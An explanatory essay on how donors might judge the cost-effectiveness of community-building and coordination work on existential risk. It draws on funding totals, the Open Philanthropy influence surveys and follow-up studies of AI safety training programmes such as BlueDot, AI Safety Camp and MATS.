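# Evaluating the cost-effectiveness of community-building and coordination work on existential risk

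## What this work is, who pays for it and what a donor needs to know

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. People who worry about such risks mostly worry about engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence. Some of them work on the risks directly, for example by testing AI systems or drafting treaties. Others do community-building and coordination work, which means recruiting, training, connecting, informing or funding the people who work on the risks directly. A short name for this work is "infrastructure", and funders also call it "field-building" or "meta" work.

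Much of the money is given for a slightly wider category than existential risk. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, uses the term "global catastrophic risks". Its *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* defines the term to include severe worldwide harm that humanity might survive, such as a pandemic that collapses the world economy.

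Lightcone Infrastructure, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is a convenient recurring example because it does several kinds of infrastructure work. It runs LessWrong, an online forum for long essays and arguments, many of them about AI. The forum drew about 4.2 million users in 2025. Lightcone also runs Lighthaven, a campus of roughly 30,000 square feet where other organisations rent space for conferences and courses. It holds its own conference there, LessOnline, which more than 600 bloggers and readers attended in 2025. In November 2025 it also ran Inkhaven, a residency where 41 writers paid to live and work at Lighthaven while publishing a post every day.

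In 2025 Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, funded training on advanced AI for arms-control negotiators. The best-known grantmaking tool is the "S-process", software that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a funder of work on catastrophic risks, uses to combine several evaluators' judgements into grants. Lightcone helped to build it. According to the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, the tool is meant to let philanthropists delegate the deliberation to advisers they trust.

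### What Lightcone costs

In 2025 Lighthaven cost about $3.6 million to run, including $1 million of mortgage interest. Clients paid about $3.2 million, and donors covered the remaining $400,000. LessWrong and Lightcone's other projects earn very little and cost about another $1.7 million. Lightcone also had to pay $1 million of interest deferred from 2024. Net of revenue, it spent $3.1 million, and it raised almost exactly that much in donations. Lightcone had no deferred payment left, so it estimated that it would need about $2 million for 2026, and it expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million.

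Even in this simple account, the cost of the work is open to argument. Dividing Lightcone's 2025 results by $3.1 million counts a bill from 2024 as a 2025 cost. Without that bill, the results per dollar look almost 50% better. Some of the organisations that rent Lighthaven are also charities that depend on donations, so part of the $3.2 million in client revenue is indirectly philanthropic money. These problems are small compared with those of measuring the results.

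### From a donation to a lower risk

A gift to an infrastructure organisation can make a catastrophe less likely only through several intermediate steps. The examples here are invented, but each is the sort of thing Lightcone's supporters hope for.

| Stage | Example | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A donation covers part of Lighthaven's costs | Nearly everything, from the accounts |
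| Activity | Writers publish a post a day for a month | Nearly everything: attendance, posts, page views |
| Changed people or ideas | A reader decides to take up AI safety research | Some of it, if the reader reports the change |
| Work done | She develops a better test for dangerous AI systems | Most of it, though its quality is a matter of opinion |
| Decisions | A government requires companies to run the test | Often the decision, seldom the reasons for it |
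| Risk | A catastrophe becomes less likely | Nothing |

The stages are easier to see than the links between them. An evaluator can establish that someone read LessWrong in 2019 and leads a safety team in 2026 without knowing whether the forum contributed to that career. The person might have found the field through a friend or a university course. Later links are harder to establish because more people influence them. A government that adopts a safety test has usually heard from dozens of organisations, and even the officials may not know which ones influenced the decision.

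The final stage also has a problem, which is that a small reduction in risk can't be observed directly. If the chance of a catastrophe this century fell from 10% to 9.9%, we would learn almost nothing about the reduction from whether the catastrophe happened, because each outcome has nearly the same probability at either level of risk.

Long chains also multiply errors. Suppose an evaluator puts a number on each of the five links between the six stages, and each number could plausibly be three times too high or too low. If all five are off by that much in the same direction, the final estimate is wrong by a factor of 243. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the plausible error falls to a factor of about 12 in either direction, which is still enough to make an outstanding charity look mediocre.

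Community-building work on existential risk can't be tested the way bednets have been, because there is only one world and no way to compare its survival with and without a forum like LessWrong. Researchers tested bednets by giving nets to some villages straight away and to others later, and counting how many children died in each group. Few steps separate the donation from the result (money buys nets, people sleep under them, fewer children die), and the trials measure the last one. Evidence of this sort can support very large sums. The charity evaluator GiveWell reported in *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) that it had committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and over $400 million more in roughly the first half of 2026, for programmes in global health and poverty. A bednet donor may still wonder whether a government would have bought the nets anyway,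 or whether the next district has as much malaria as the last one, but she starts from a measured number of deaths averted per net.

### Counterfactuals, displacement and the next dollar

Cost-effectiveness is the good a programme does divided by what it costs. "The good it does" has to mean its counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it:

cost-effectiveness = (outcome with the programme − outcome without it) ÷ cost

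Only the first term in the brackets is observable. Inkhaven shows how large the second could be. Its residents wrote 212 of the 748 posts that appeared on LessWrong in November 2025, and their posts received an average score of 50 from readers' votes, compared with 27.8 for everyone else's. These figures are evidence of activity, and of quality as judged by LessWrong's readers. To estimate impact, one would also have to know how many of the 212 posts the same people would have written anyway, whether at home that month, in December, or on their own blogs.

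Displacement is when a programme draws in activity that would otherwise have happened elsewhere. Some critics of LessWrong think the whole forum does this. They believe most of its essays would have appeared on independent blogs without it, where they might have reached more people.

Careers can be displaced as well. CEARCH, the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research, interviewed donors and experts for a study of how this kind of work is funded. One donor had been among the largest supporters of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, but later stopped considering it. Commenting on the study, the donor granted that 80,000 Hours had enormous influence but added that "influence is not impact", and gave the hypothetical example of Bob, who is doing good work in a cause that many people consider a top priority. Bob defers to the view that AI matters more, switches, and ends up in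 a job that suits him less well and whose effects he can't quite describe. A tally of career changes would count Bob as a success, but to judge whether he is one, an evaluator has to subtract the value of the work he gave up.

If a foundation would have filled a charity's budget gap anyway, a private gift to that charity in effect pays for the foundation's next-best grant instead. Matching schemes are meant to do the opposite, so that a gift brings the charity extra money from another funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund agreed to add 12.5% to donations to Lightcone, on up to $2.6 million of donations, so every $8 from other donors should bring in another $1. That dollar is a gain only if it would otherwise have gone unspent or to something less useful.

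A donor also needs to distinguish a programme's average cost-effectiveness from its marginal cost-effectiveness. If V(B) is the good a programme does with budget B, the average is V(B)/B. The marginal figure is (V(B + b) − V(B))/b, where b is a small amount of extra money. The donor needs the marginal figure because it measures what her donation would add. Evaluations nearly always report something like the average, because it can be worked out from what has already happened.

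A programme's average cost per added researcher can be very different from the cost of adding one more. Imagine a summer school that spends $1 million a year. Thirty of its graduates take jobs in AI safety, but ten would have done so anyway, so the school adds 20 researchers at $50,000 each. A mentoring scheme adds researchers at $100,000 each, so it looks half as good. Both ask for another $200,000. The summer school has already admitted its best applicants, so it would spend the money on people further down its list, one of whom would change career as a result. The mentoring scheme has been turning away strong applicants because it can't pay more mentors, and would add two researchers at its usual cost. A donor who goes by the averages would choose the summer school, even though the next researcher costs $200,000 there and $100,000 at the mentoring scheme. She may never discover the mistake,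 because the summer school will then have added 21 researchers for $1.2 million, about $57,000 each, and will still look far better than the mentoring scheme.

An extra dollar can do more good as a budget grows. Lightcone, for example, needed to raise $1.4 million to survive 2026. If it had been heading for slightly less, a gift that closed the gap would have saved the whole organisation and done much more good per dollar than average. Once it had raised $2 million, enough to carry on as before, the next gift would have paid for new projects or a reserve. The value of a donation therefore depends partly on how much others have given by the time it arrives.

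### Who pays

CEARCH did its study for Meta Charity Funders, a circle of donors who wanted to know which parts of the field were underfunded. It added up spending on the infrastructure of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. The total was $109 million in 2021, $193 million in 2022 and $117 million in 2023. CEARCH left out grants from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in 2022, because the bankruptcy estate was demanding them back.

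Only part of this spending is relevant here, because the figures include infrastructure for global health and animal welfare. Of the $419 million over three years, $274 million went to "longtermist" work, which in practice means AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons and similar areas. Within that, $106 million went to developing talent and $153 million to a mixed category of events, shared offices, local groups, fellowships and general community building. Together these come to about $86 million a year, which is probably the best available figure for what donors spent on existential-risk infrastructure in the period.

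Open Philanthropy supplied $299 million of the $419 million. Its grants for building up the catastrophic-risk field tripled in 2022 and then fell back to twice their 2021 level, and the total rose and fell with them. CEARCH also thought community building might be less valuable to fund unless the organisations could show, through analyses checked by outsiders, that they produced impact as well as engagement.

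The figures for later years come from individual funders and don't add up to a comparable total. Coefficient Giving's fund for cross-cutting work on catastrophic risks, which pays for research fellowships, field-building and career support, has given over $400 million in more than 250 grants. This is separate from the $400 million in Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026), which is the total of a single year's grants for people's health and farm animals.

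The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is much smaller and mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives an expected total of $34.92 million for that year's round, in which twelve people advised on the grants. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) has a slightly lower total, with about $29 million for AI and $2.5 million for biosecurity. The remaining $3 million or so is split between effective altruism community building, longevity, fertility, forecasting and several other causes. The breakdown by cause doesn't show how much of the AI money paid for infrastructure. SFF's *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* estimates $10 million to $20 million for the main track of the 2026 round.

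Longview, one of the smaller institutions, advises large donors. In 2025 it directed over $50 million to more than 50 projects on catastrophic and existential risks, including both infrastructure and direct work. Private donors provide the rest of the funding. They provide most of Lightcone's, since several institutions that used to support it have stopped or cut back for political or institutional reasons.

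### The Anthropic money

All of these sums may soon look small compared with donations from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and its co-founders. The company began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, as James Pollard of the Associated Press reported in KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The IPO valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which KSL put at $112 billion at the offer price, and the company is placing 5% of its shares in a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund.

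Staff have made pledges too. About half take part in a scheme in which Anthropic matches gifts of shares (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). It matches longer-serving employees' gifts three to one and newer employees' one to one. The news site TechCrunch estimates that employees have pledged perhaps $23 billion and that the company's match is about $53 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*.

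None of this is cash yet, and the amounts will change with the share price. No one has promised that it will go to existential risk, either. Anthropic has talked about using its fund for the effects of AI on jobs, and charities in global health and animal welfare are courting the same donors. But TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of the employees' money would go to AI safety research and to organisations connected with effective altruism. Even one per cent of the founders' pledge would be about $1.1 billion, more than nine times everything CEARCH counted for 2023.

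The limited evidence about infrastructure comes mostly from years when the whole field ran on one or two hundred million dollars. At best, it shows the average return at that size. The new donors will want to know the marginal return, such as what the extra money achieves when a programme's budget triples, and good results at the old budget are weak evidence about that.

They do have a little time. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most of them must commit to each sale in advance, and many must then wait 60 days. KSL reported that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares before spring 2027. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* gives a release schedule taken from the prospectus. The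 largest release, of up to 3 billion shares, comes just after the results for the first quarter of the 2027 financial year or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever comes first.

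## Surveys that ask people what influenced them

Asking people is the obvious way to find out whether a forum or conference changed their careers. Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people in 2020, using a questionnaire that took most of them around three hours, and about 350 in 2023. Fundraisers and grantmakers still cite both surveys.

Eli Rose published the results of the first survey as a series of posts. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (2021) describes the respondents, and the other posts cover the methods and findings. Rose ran the survey with Claire Zabel, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in this area. They wanted to know which programmes had drawn people into longtermist work or made them better at it, so they could choose grants better. They published only the ten highest scores on each measure because they thought a public list of low scorers would hurt those organisations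 more than the evidence justified.

### Who answered

Zabel and Rose asked advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity to name people whose careers looked especially valuable. Their rough test was that an adviser should be willing to spend at least a few hours a year helping the person, and to give up a one-time $150,000 donation to the adviser's second-favourite organisation rather than see the person permanently lose the chance to work in the field.

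They also looked for people they had first noticed since mid-2017, because they cared most about which programmes were working at the time. This only partly succeeded, since respondents had on average first heard of effective altruism or related ideas in 2015. Rose guessed in *Introduction & Takeaways* that most of the effects they reported happened between 2015 and 2018. The survey therefore missed much of what older programmes had done earlier, and nearly everything that newer ones were doing by 2020.

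Of the 242 people invited, 217 answered, each in return for $200 or an equal donation. Because about 90% responded, the people who declined can't have changed the results much. The choice of whom to invite matters far more. Some of the advisers worked at organisations that the survey asked about, and leaders of several of those organisations commented on its design. Open Philanthropy could also see who gave which answers, which may have made people more polite about a funder they hoped to get money from.

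Even within this group, Zabel and Rose thought some careers were worth much more than others, so they gave each respondent a numerical weight. One adviser reviewed everyone's career history and plans and proposed a number for each person. Other advisers gave their own numbers where they disagreed, and Open Philanthropy averaged them. Two people with a weight of 50 were meant to represent as much expected good as one person with a weight of 100. Most weights were below 100 and a few were far higher, so the weighted results depend heavily on a few people.

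Rose stressed that the weights were guesses. People who had been in the field longer tended to get higher weights, partly because they had had more time to do something impressive. Rose tried leaving out everyone with a weight of 25 or less, about 30% of the respondents, and found that the main results barely changed. But those people contributed little to the weighted results anyway, so removing them doesn't test what would happen if the advisers had misjudged a few of the people with the highest weights.

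### From a rating to a score

The survey began with open questions. It asked people to think back to their teens and list whatever had raised the good they expected to do above what was normal for people of similar background and ability, such as siblings or classmates. They then picked the four most important factors.

This produced 867 listings. About 38% were particular organisations, pieces of writing, discussion groups or people. The rest included medical school, a supportive family and a generally altruistic mindset. Only 45% to 50% of all listings had a clear connection with effective altruism or neighbouring communities, so even in this group, about half of what people credited was something infrastructure donors don't pay for.

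Only then did the survey show people a list of 34 influences, made up of organisations, books and blogs, and places to meet online or in person. For each one, respondents said how it had affected their ability to do good. Open Philanthropy turned the answers into "impact points". "Slightly helped" scored 1, "helped" scored 3 and "helped a lot" scored 10. The three grades of hindrance scored −1, −3 and −10. Nobody could use either of the extreme ratings more than three times. The score for an influence was then:

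net weighted points = sum, over all respondents, of (respondent's weight × respondent's rating)

If someone ticked more than one rating for the same influence, Rose took the average. Suppose a respondent with a weight of 40 says that 80,000 Hours slightly hindered her and also helped her. Her rating is (−1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 1, so she adds 40 points to 80,000 Hours' total. A respondent with a weight of 200 who says it helped him a lot adds 2,000 points, 50 times as many. An influence's share of the points is its total divided by the total for all influences.

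Finally, respondents named the three influences on the list that had helped them most. Rose could now measure the same thing in four ways:

| Measure | Did the question name the influences? | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of top factors | No | The four most important factors of any kind | Few listings for any one influence |
| Mentions in open answers | No | Every influence that people brought up | A passing mention counts as much as a life-changing one |
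| Share of impact points | Yes | Large and small effects, including bad ones | The 1, 3, 10 scale is arbitrary |
| Share of top influences | Yes | The three most helpful of the 34 | Leaves out moderate effects |

Some rankings on the first measure depend on only a few answers. In the unweighted version, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences and an online forum, came third. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, came fourth, and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, came fifth. Fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents listed each of them, so the order could have changed if two or three people had remembered their influences differently.

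### What people credited

Seven influences did well on every measure Rose used: the organisations 80,000 Hours, CEA and the Future of Humanity Institute; local and university effective altruism groups; and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. LessWrong, CFAR and OpenAI did as well on some measures and worse on others. Organisations got 60% to 70% of the credit that went to the 34 influences, and books and other writing got 20% to 30%.

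Only one measure also included conversations with particular people, which received about 30% of the credit, compared with 40% for organisations. Donors can't fund these conversations directly. They can pay for the conference where two people meet, but a respondent may credit the friend and forget the conference. When 80,000 Hours had paid the person who gave the advice, Rose usually split the credit equally between the coach and the charity. He called such splits judgement calls, but formal rules for dividing credit also require assumptions.

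No influence got more than 10% of the impact points. The highest-scoring influence got about 40 times as many points as the lowest, and every influence had a positive total. Rose and Zabel had thought it plausible that a few community-building efforts had done over 100 times as much for the respondents as the rest, but the survey results did not support this.

The method would have had trouble detecting such differences, though. A respondent could give at most ten points to a book that led to her whole career, and at least one to something she had half forgotten. If the true ratio was 1,000 to 1, the scale reduced it to 10 to 1. Counting top factors also compresses differences, because each listing counts once however much it mattered.

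The comparison of weighted and unweighted scores is better evidence for a flat distribution. If a few programmes had produced most of the exceptional people, those programmes should have risen sharply once those people counted for more. Mostly they didn't, and programmes that had helped many respondents had usually helped the highly weighted ones too.

A flat list can also hide large differences within one entry. Effective altruism groups were one of the 34 items, but four groups, at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard, received between 40% and 55% of all the credit given to groups. The scores are not adjusted for size or cost, so an organisation with 40 times as many points as another may simply have spent 40 times as much.

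Respondents reported little harm. Negative ratings made up less than 10% of the points for all but a few influences. Organisations and writings associated with the rationalist community around LessWrong got negative reactions more often than others, although some still had high totals.

OpenAI was the main case where the weights mattered. It ranked near the top on the weighted measures and substantially lower on the unweighted ones. Its employees tended to have high weights, and they tended to say that their employer had increased the good they could do. (The survey took place before a group of staff left OpenAI and founded Anthropic.)

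I would be wary of using this to compare OpenAI with, say, LessWrong. The advisers set the weights based on people's careers, so a job at a leading AI company may have raised both a respondent's weight and the rating she gave the company. And someone who says her job helps her do good is mostly describing the job, whereas a funder of community building wants to know whether the company drew her into the field.

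### How the wording changed the answers

Open Philanthropy was itself one of the 34 influences. It ranked first or second on the two measures where respondents saw the list, but 13th or 15th on the two where they had to think of influences themselves. Local and university groups ranked higher when respondents answered unprompted (first, or tied for first with 80,000 Hours) than when they saw the list (fourth or seventh).

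Rose suggested mostly ignoring Open Philanthropy's own score, because its name was on the survey and some respondents may have been crediting it for grants that funded other items on the list. The list also seems to have changed people's answers more generally. Rose checked 50 respondents in detail and found that about a fifth had contradicted themselves. They had named one organisation, piece of writing or group among the most important factors in their lives, but when they picked the most helpful items from the list, they left it out and chose something they hadn't named before.

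A list may jog people's memories, in which case the prompted answers are better. Or people may find "did this help you?" hard to answer and answer "do I like it?" instead. Rose couldn't tell which effect was stronger and recommended giving the four measures about equal weight. Equal weighting is reasonable for errors that affect only one or two measures, but it doesn't reduce errors they share, and all four rely on the same 217 people's accounts of what would have happened to them otherwise.

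The list doesn't seem to have left out any major influence. In open-ended answers, people mentioned many things that weren't on it, but none came up often. The most common was the blog Wait But Why, which mattered to just a few people.

### What a point costs

Open Philanthropy calculated cost-effectiveness by dividing each organisation's spending by its weighted impact points. Oliver Habryka (2024) published the resulting table in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, an appeal for donations to Lightcone, which he runs. The last column gives the reciprocal of each figure, so that higher is better.

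| Organisation | Dollars per net weighted point | Points per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 9 | 111 |
| LessWrong (since 2017) | 46 | 22 |
| 80,000 Hours | 88 | 11 |
| CEA with the EA Forum | 223 | 4.5 |
| CFAR | 273 | 3.7 |

In the table, SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers, appears about 30 times as cost-effective as CFAR. But volunteers do most of SPARC's work, and the table treats their time as free, as Habryka pointed out. LessWrong has a similar advantage that he didn't mention. Its users write nearly everything on it without pay, while 80,000 Hours has to pay people to write and give advice. If those users would otherwise have spent their evenings on research, the loss of that research should also count against the forum, though it doesn't appear in its accounts.

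LessWrong also got a new team in 2017, and the survey counted the forum before and after that date as separate influences. The new team inherited the forum's name, its archive and part of its audience from earlier work, and the $46 excludes the cost of that work. On the other hand, most of the effects the survey recorded happened from 2015 to 2018, so it covered only the new team's first year or two.

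The selection of organisations isn't neutral either. Open Philanthropy chose them partly by whose budgets were easy to find, and Habryka removed one that had done worse than LessWrong, at that organisation's request. The table gives a rough ranking of the five, but it doesn't show whether any of them is worth funding, because nobody knows how much a weighted point reduces the risk of a catastrophe.

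### Mentions per million dollars

The 2023 survey was similar. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a later post by a Coefficient Giving grantmaker, respondents to the two surveys included staff at AI companies and at technical and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. Part of the aim was to evaluate the grants the grantmaker's own team had made.

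In one section, Open Philanthropy asked about many influences by name and then had respondents choose their top four. It shared how often each came up, rounded to the nearest five, but no costs. Habryka supplied the costs himself. He estimated each organisation's average annual budget from 2020 to early 2023 and divided the mentions by the total. He didn't give the exact length of the period, so the last column here assumes three and a quarter years:

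| Project | Mentions | Budget per year | Mentions per $1 million, Habryka | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 125 | $6 million | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| University groups | 90 | $5 million | 5 | 5.5 |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 70 | $6 million | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Lightcone, including LessWrong | 55 | $2.3 million | 6.8 | 7.4 |

Two of Habryka's four figures match the corrected ones, but no single length of time reproduces all four. Reproducing his figure for the conferences requires about 3.2 years, and the one for the university groups requires 3.6. He probably worked from less rounded budgets than the ones he printed. The correction doesn't change the order, but it increases Lightcone's lead over 80,000 Hours from 6% to 15%.

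Either lead is too small to rely on. If 80,000 Hours had spent $5.2 million a year instead of $6 million, the two would be level. The budget for university groups is even less certain. Habryka found one grant of about $6 million over a little more than two years, saw others that also seemed to be for groups, and guessed $5 million a year. If the true figure was $3.7 million, the groups would be at the top of the table.

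The mentions and the spending may also cover different periods. In the 2020 survey, two to four years often passed between someone first hearing of these ideas and becoming involved enough for an adviser to recommend them. If the same was true in 2023, many of the mentions were for things that happened before 2020, but Habryka divided them by money spent afterwards, which would make an organisation that had grown quickly look worse than it was. The counts are also of prompted mentions, because respondents had just gone through the influences by name. Habryka left out Open Philanthropy, which came fourth with 60 mentions, as an artefact of the survey.

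He called the exercise "an abuse of numbers", and concluded that Lightcone was competitive with the best options but that the case for its being the best was unstable. This seems about right. In both tables, LessWrong or Lightcone did better per dollar than 80,000 Hours, which did better than CEA or its conferences. But LessWrong got almost twice as many points per dollar as 80,000 Hours in 2020, while Lightcone was barely ahead of it in 2023.

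### Rose on the next dollar

Rose, who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's earlier grants to Lightcone, replied to the 2024 appeal. By then Open Philanthropy's main donor had withdrawn from the area, and he had no grant to decide on. He thought the surveys were good evidence that LessWrong had strongly affected people's careers and work in AI safety, and that Habryka's method broadly made sense as a rough calculation.

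He also warned that a ratio of results to costs can mislead when only a few people have been through a programme. He didn't think this was a problem for LessWrong, which many respondents had mentioned. It might well be a problem for SPARC, which is so small that a couple of highly weighted alumni could account for much of the $9 figure.

His larger reservation was that both tables show averages. A forum's users write most of its content, so he thought it plausible that extra money for LessWrong would add much less than the money that kept it running. He guessed that its returns diminished more steeply than those of many other grantees, "perhaps by something like 3x-10x", and called the number very made-up.

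Rose didn't say exactly what the factor multiplies, so there is no correct way to apply it to the table. If it means that, relative to the other organisations, an extra dollar to LessWrong buys only a third to a tenth as many points as the average suggests, then the cost of a point rises from $46 to between $138 and $460. LessWrong would rank below 80,000 Hours at $138 and below every other organisation in the table at $460. So the factor, a guess that Rose called made-up, matters more to a donor than all the data in the survey.

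Rose thought extra money would be more useful because Lightcone's staff were taking large pay cuts and had little slack, and because he believed careful design could improve online discussion. But he was sceptical of some of the projects on Habryka's wish list. He still thought donors who shared Lightcone's goals could reasonably consider it one of their best options.

### People who aren't in the sample

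Rose described the 2020 data as mainly about success stories. Open Philanthropy looked for people who were doing valuable work and asked how they got there. It learned very little about people who started on the same path and left, or who might have started under other conditions.

Two hypothetical courses on AI safety show why this matters. Each had 100 students, ten of whom now work in the field and say the course helped a lot, so each course gets 100 unweighted points. At the first, the other 90 students went back to what they were doing before. At the second, 15 of the other 90 had arrived planning to work on AI safety but gave up the idea because they found the course so off-putting. The second course may well have made the field smaller, but it gets the same score because the survey doesn't include any of those 15. This is one reason the small number of negative points tells us little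 about harm.

The respondents' advice has the same problem. On average they had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at 20, and they thought the best age would have been 16. Rose took this as meaningful evidence for reaching out to school pupils, even after allowing for people wanting to seem as if they had always been sympathetic. But the respondents were people who liked the ideas when they met them. The survey left out anyone who heard the ideas at 16, found them repellent and never came back, and who might have recommended waiting until 20.

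The invitations also skewed the sample. Open Philanthropy wanted people who knew effective altruism well or had a close tie to someone in the community, so that such personal questions wouldn't seem strange. A researcher who came to AI safety through an ordinary computer science degree and had no contact with the community was therefore less likely to be invited. The survey can compare LessWrong with 80,000 Hours as influences on people inside the community, but it is a poor guide to how much of the whole field's work the community is responsible for.

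An open survey avoids some of this. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* didn't require an invitation and had about ten times as many respondents. When asked what had most increased their ability to do good, 38.7% of them chose personal contacts, 37.1% the 80,000 Hours website and 32.1% GiveWell. GiveWell isn't among the top influences in Open Philanthropy's survey, as one would expect, because that survey selected people who work on the long-term future, while the EA Survey covers the whole movement. It is more reassuring that 80,000 Hours and personal contact are prominent in both.

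The open survey also asked what had harmed people's involvement. Most respondents (57.5%) chose none of the listed factors. The most common complaints were about personal contacts (13.2%) and 80,000 Hours (9.6%), which also led the positive list. Rethink Priorities noted that this may be partly because more people had come across them. Counts of both positive and negative mentions partly measure how many people a programme reaches.

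People who have left a movement mostly don't fill in its surveys, so the open survey has a success bias too. Rethink Priorities also pointed out that people tend to avoid things they expect to dislike, which is a reason for caution when using either survey to judge expansion. Even if everyone who went to a conference benefited, the people who stayed away might not have, and a bigger conference would have to attract those people.

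Much of the argument for funding this work still rests on the surveys of 2020 and 2023. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* cites them, along with many individual conversations, as suggesting that past efforts had "large and predictable effects" on people now in AI safety. The surveys support "large", at least in the opinion of the people affected. "Predictable" is a claim about future participants, and to check it someone would have to start with everyone who joined a programme and count how many went on to work in AI safety.

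## Following participants after a programme

Several training programmes have tried this. They start from a list of everyone who took part, including the people who lost interest, and find out some time later where each of them works. Dividing the programme's cost by the number working in the field gives a cost per researcher. A careful evaluator first subtracts the people who would have got there anyway:

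cost per added researcher = cost ÷ (participants later in the field − participants who would have entered anyway)

Suppose a course costs $300,000 and has 100 participants, 40 of whom work in AI safety two years later. With no subtraction, each researcher costs $7,500. With one, the answer depends on a number that nobody can look up:

| Would have entered anyway | Added by the course | Cost per added researcher |
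|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | $10,000 |
| 20 | 20 | $15,000 |
| 30 | 10 | $30,000 |
| 35 | 5 | $60,000 |

The accounts and the participants' careers are the same in every row, but the cost rises sixfold. Small errors in the evaluator's estimate also change the cost more towards the bottom of the table. An error of two people changes the cost by about 7% if the estimate is 10, but if the estimate is 35, the true cost could be anywhere from $43,000 to $100,000.

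The plain count of 40 is still useful as an upper limit on how many people the course recruited into AI safety. If only three of the 100 participants had gone into the field, the course couldn't have recruited more than three, whatever they might have done without it. Evaluators can therefore use follow-up more reliably to rule out a programme than to recommend one.

### Estimating who would have come anyway

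BlueDot Impact runs courses on AI safety, mostly online. Its *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* traces the careers of the 342 people admitted to one course, which cost about £440 per person to run. Judging by their application forms, 18 already worked on AI safety when they were accepted. About two years later, BlueDot staff checked everyone's public profiles, sent out a survey, and found 123 people (36%) working on AI safety roughly full-time, an increase of 105.

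Twenty of those 105 had shown no interest in an AI safety career when they applied. BlueDot compared their original plans with their survey answers and judged that most of them wouldn't be in the field without the course, though its summary counts all 20 that way. The other 85 already wanted to work in AI safety and had some idea of how to do so.

The course cost about £150,000, or £1,400 for each of the 105 and £7,500 for each of the 20. Either figure could be wrong. Some of the 20 might have become interested anyway during two years in which AI was constantly in the news, and some of the 85 might have given up without the course. BlueDot replies that the course also helped the 85 find good jobs sooner and do them better. This could matter a lot, since getting ten people into the field a year early adds about as much work as one extra ten-year career. But BlueDot didn't estimate how much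 sooner they started. It also had no reliable record in 2022 of who came to the sessions or did the reading, so the 123 may include people who barely took part.

AI Safety Camp puts people interested in AI safety into small teams, which work on a project with a research mentor for a few weeks. The organisers hired a research consultancy, Arb Research, to evaluate it. For its *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Arb looked up 101 people who had attended one of three online camps. Of these, 48 had published something on AI or AI safety, and 21 had done so only after the camp (not counting the camp project itself). Arb then removed everyone who already had research experience in AI or a related field, because they were probably heading into the field anyway, which left eight people.

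This is a rule of thumb, since the camp might have led an experienced machine-learning researcher to turn to safety, and a beginner might have entered the field another way. People who went into policy or started running courses may not have published anything, so they could be missing.

Arb guessed that the camp turns 5% to 10% of its participants into researchers who wouldn't otherwise have joined the field, and gave this range a 70% chance of being right. The organisers had proposed annual budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 for roughly 100 people a year. The smaller budget with the higher rate gives $6,000 per new researcher, and the larger budget with the lower rate gives $60,000. Arb's main range, $12,000 to $30,000, comes from the other two combinations, so the $30,000 figure assumes both the larger budget and the higher rate. At the rate Arb counted, eight in 101, the larger budget gives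 about $38,000 per new researcher.

Nobody has paid any of these prices, because they combine the results of past camps with the proposed budgets of future, mostly larger ones. Arb compared them with costs it estimated from the grants database of the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many individual researchers. A year of training for a would-be AI safety researcher cost about $53,000, and a year's funding for a researcher cost about $80,000. Even near the top of its range, the camp's price would be lower than the cost of a year's funding for a researcher.

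Arb Research had a conflict of interest, which it disclosed, because both its directors were alumni of the camp. The assessment presents one of them, Gavin Leech, as a typical example of the researchers the camp produces. Sam Holton led the work independently, although the directors and the camp's organisers could comment before publication. Holton had expected nearly all participants to be on their way into AI safety already, and was surprised by how many weren't.

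MATS is a longer and more expensive programme in which experienced researchers mentor newcomers. In 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four rounds, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 78% worked on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) or on keeping AI systems under control: 49% in jobs or internships, and 29% independently.

The survey asked alumni whether particular results would have happened without MATS. For example, 78% said that a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have. "Possibly" is weak evidence that MATS made the difference, and the published results don't show how many alumni would have entered the field anyway.

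In its call for applications for summer 2026, MATS reported that about 80% of its 446 alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. It didn't explain how it got this figure, and it didn't subtract alumni who would have entered the field anyway. Each participant in the 2026 round was to receive a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing, so 100 participants would cost at least $2.7 million before housing, travel and staff. If 80 of them end up in the field and 40 would have been there anyway, each added researcher costs about $68,000. That rises to $270,000 if 70 would have been there anyway.

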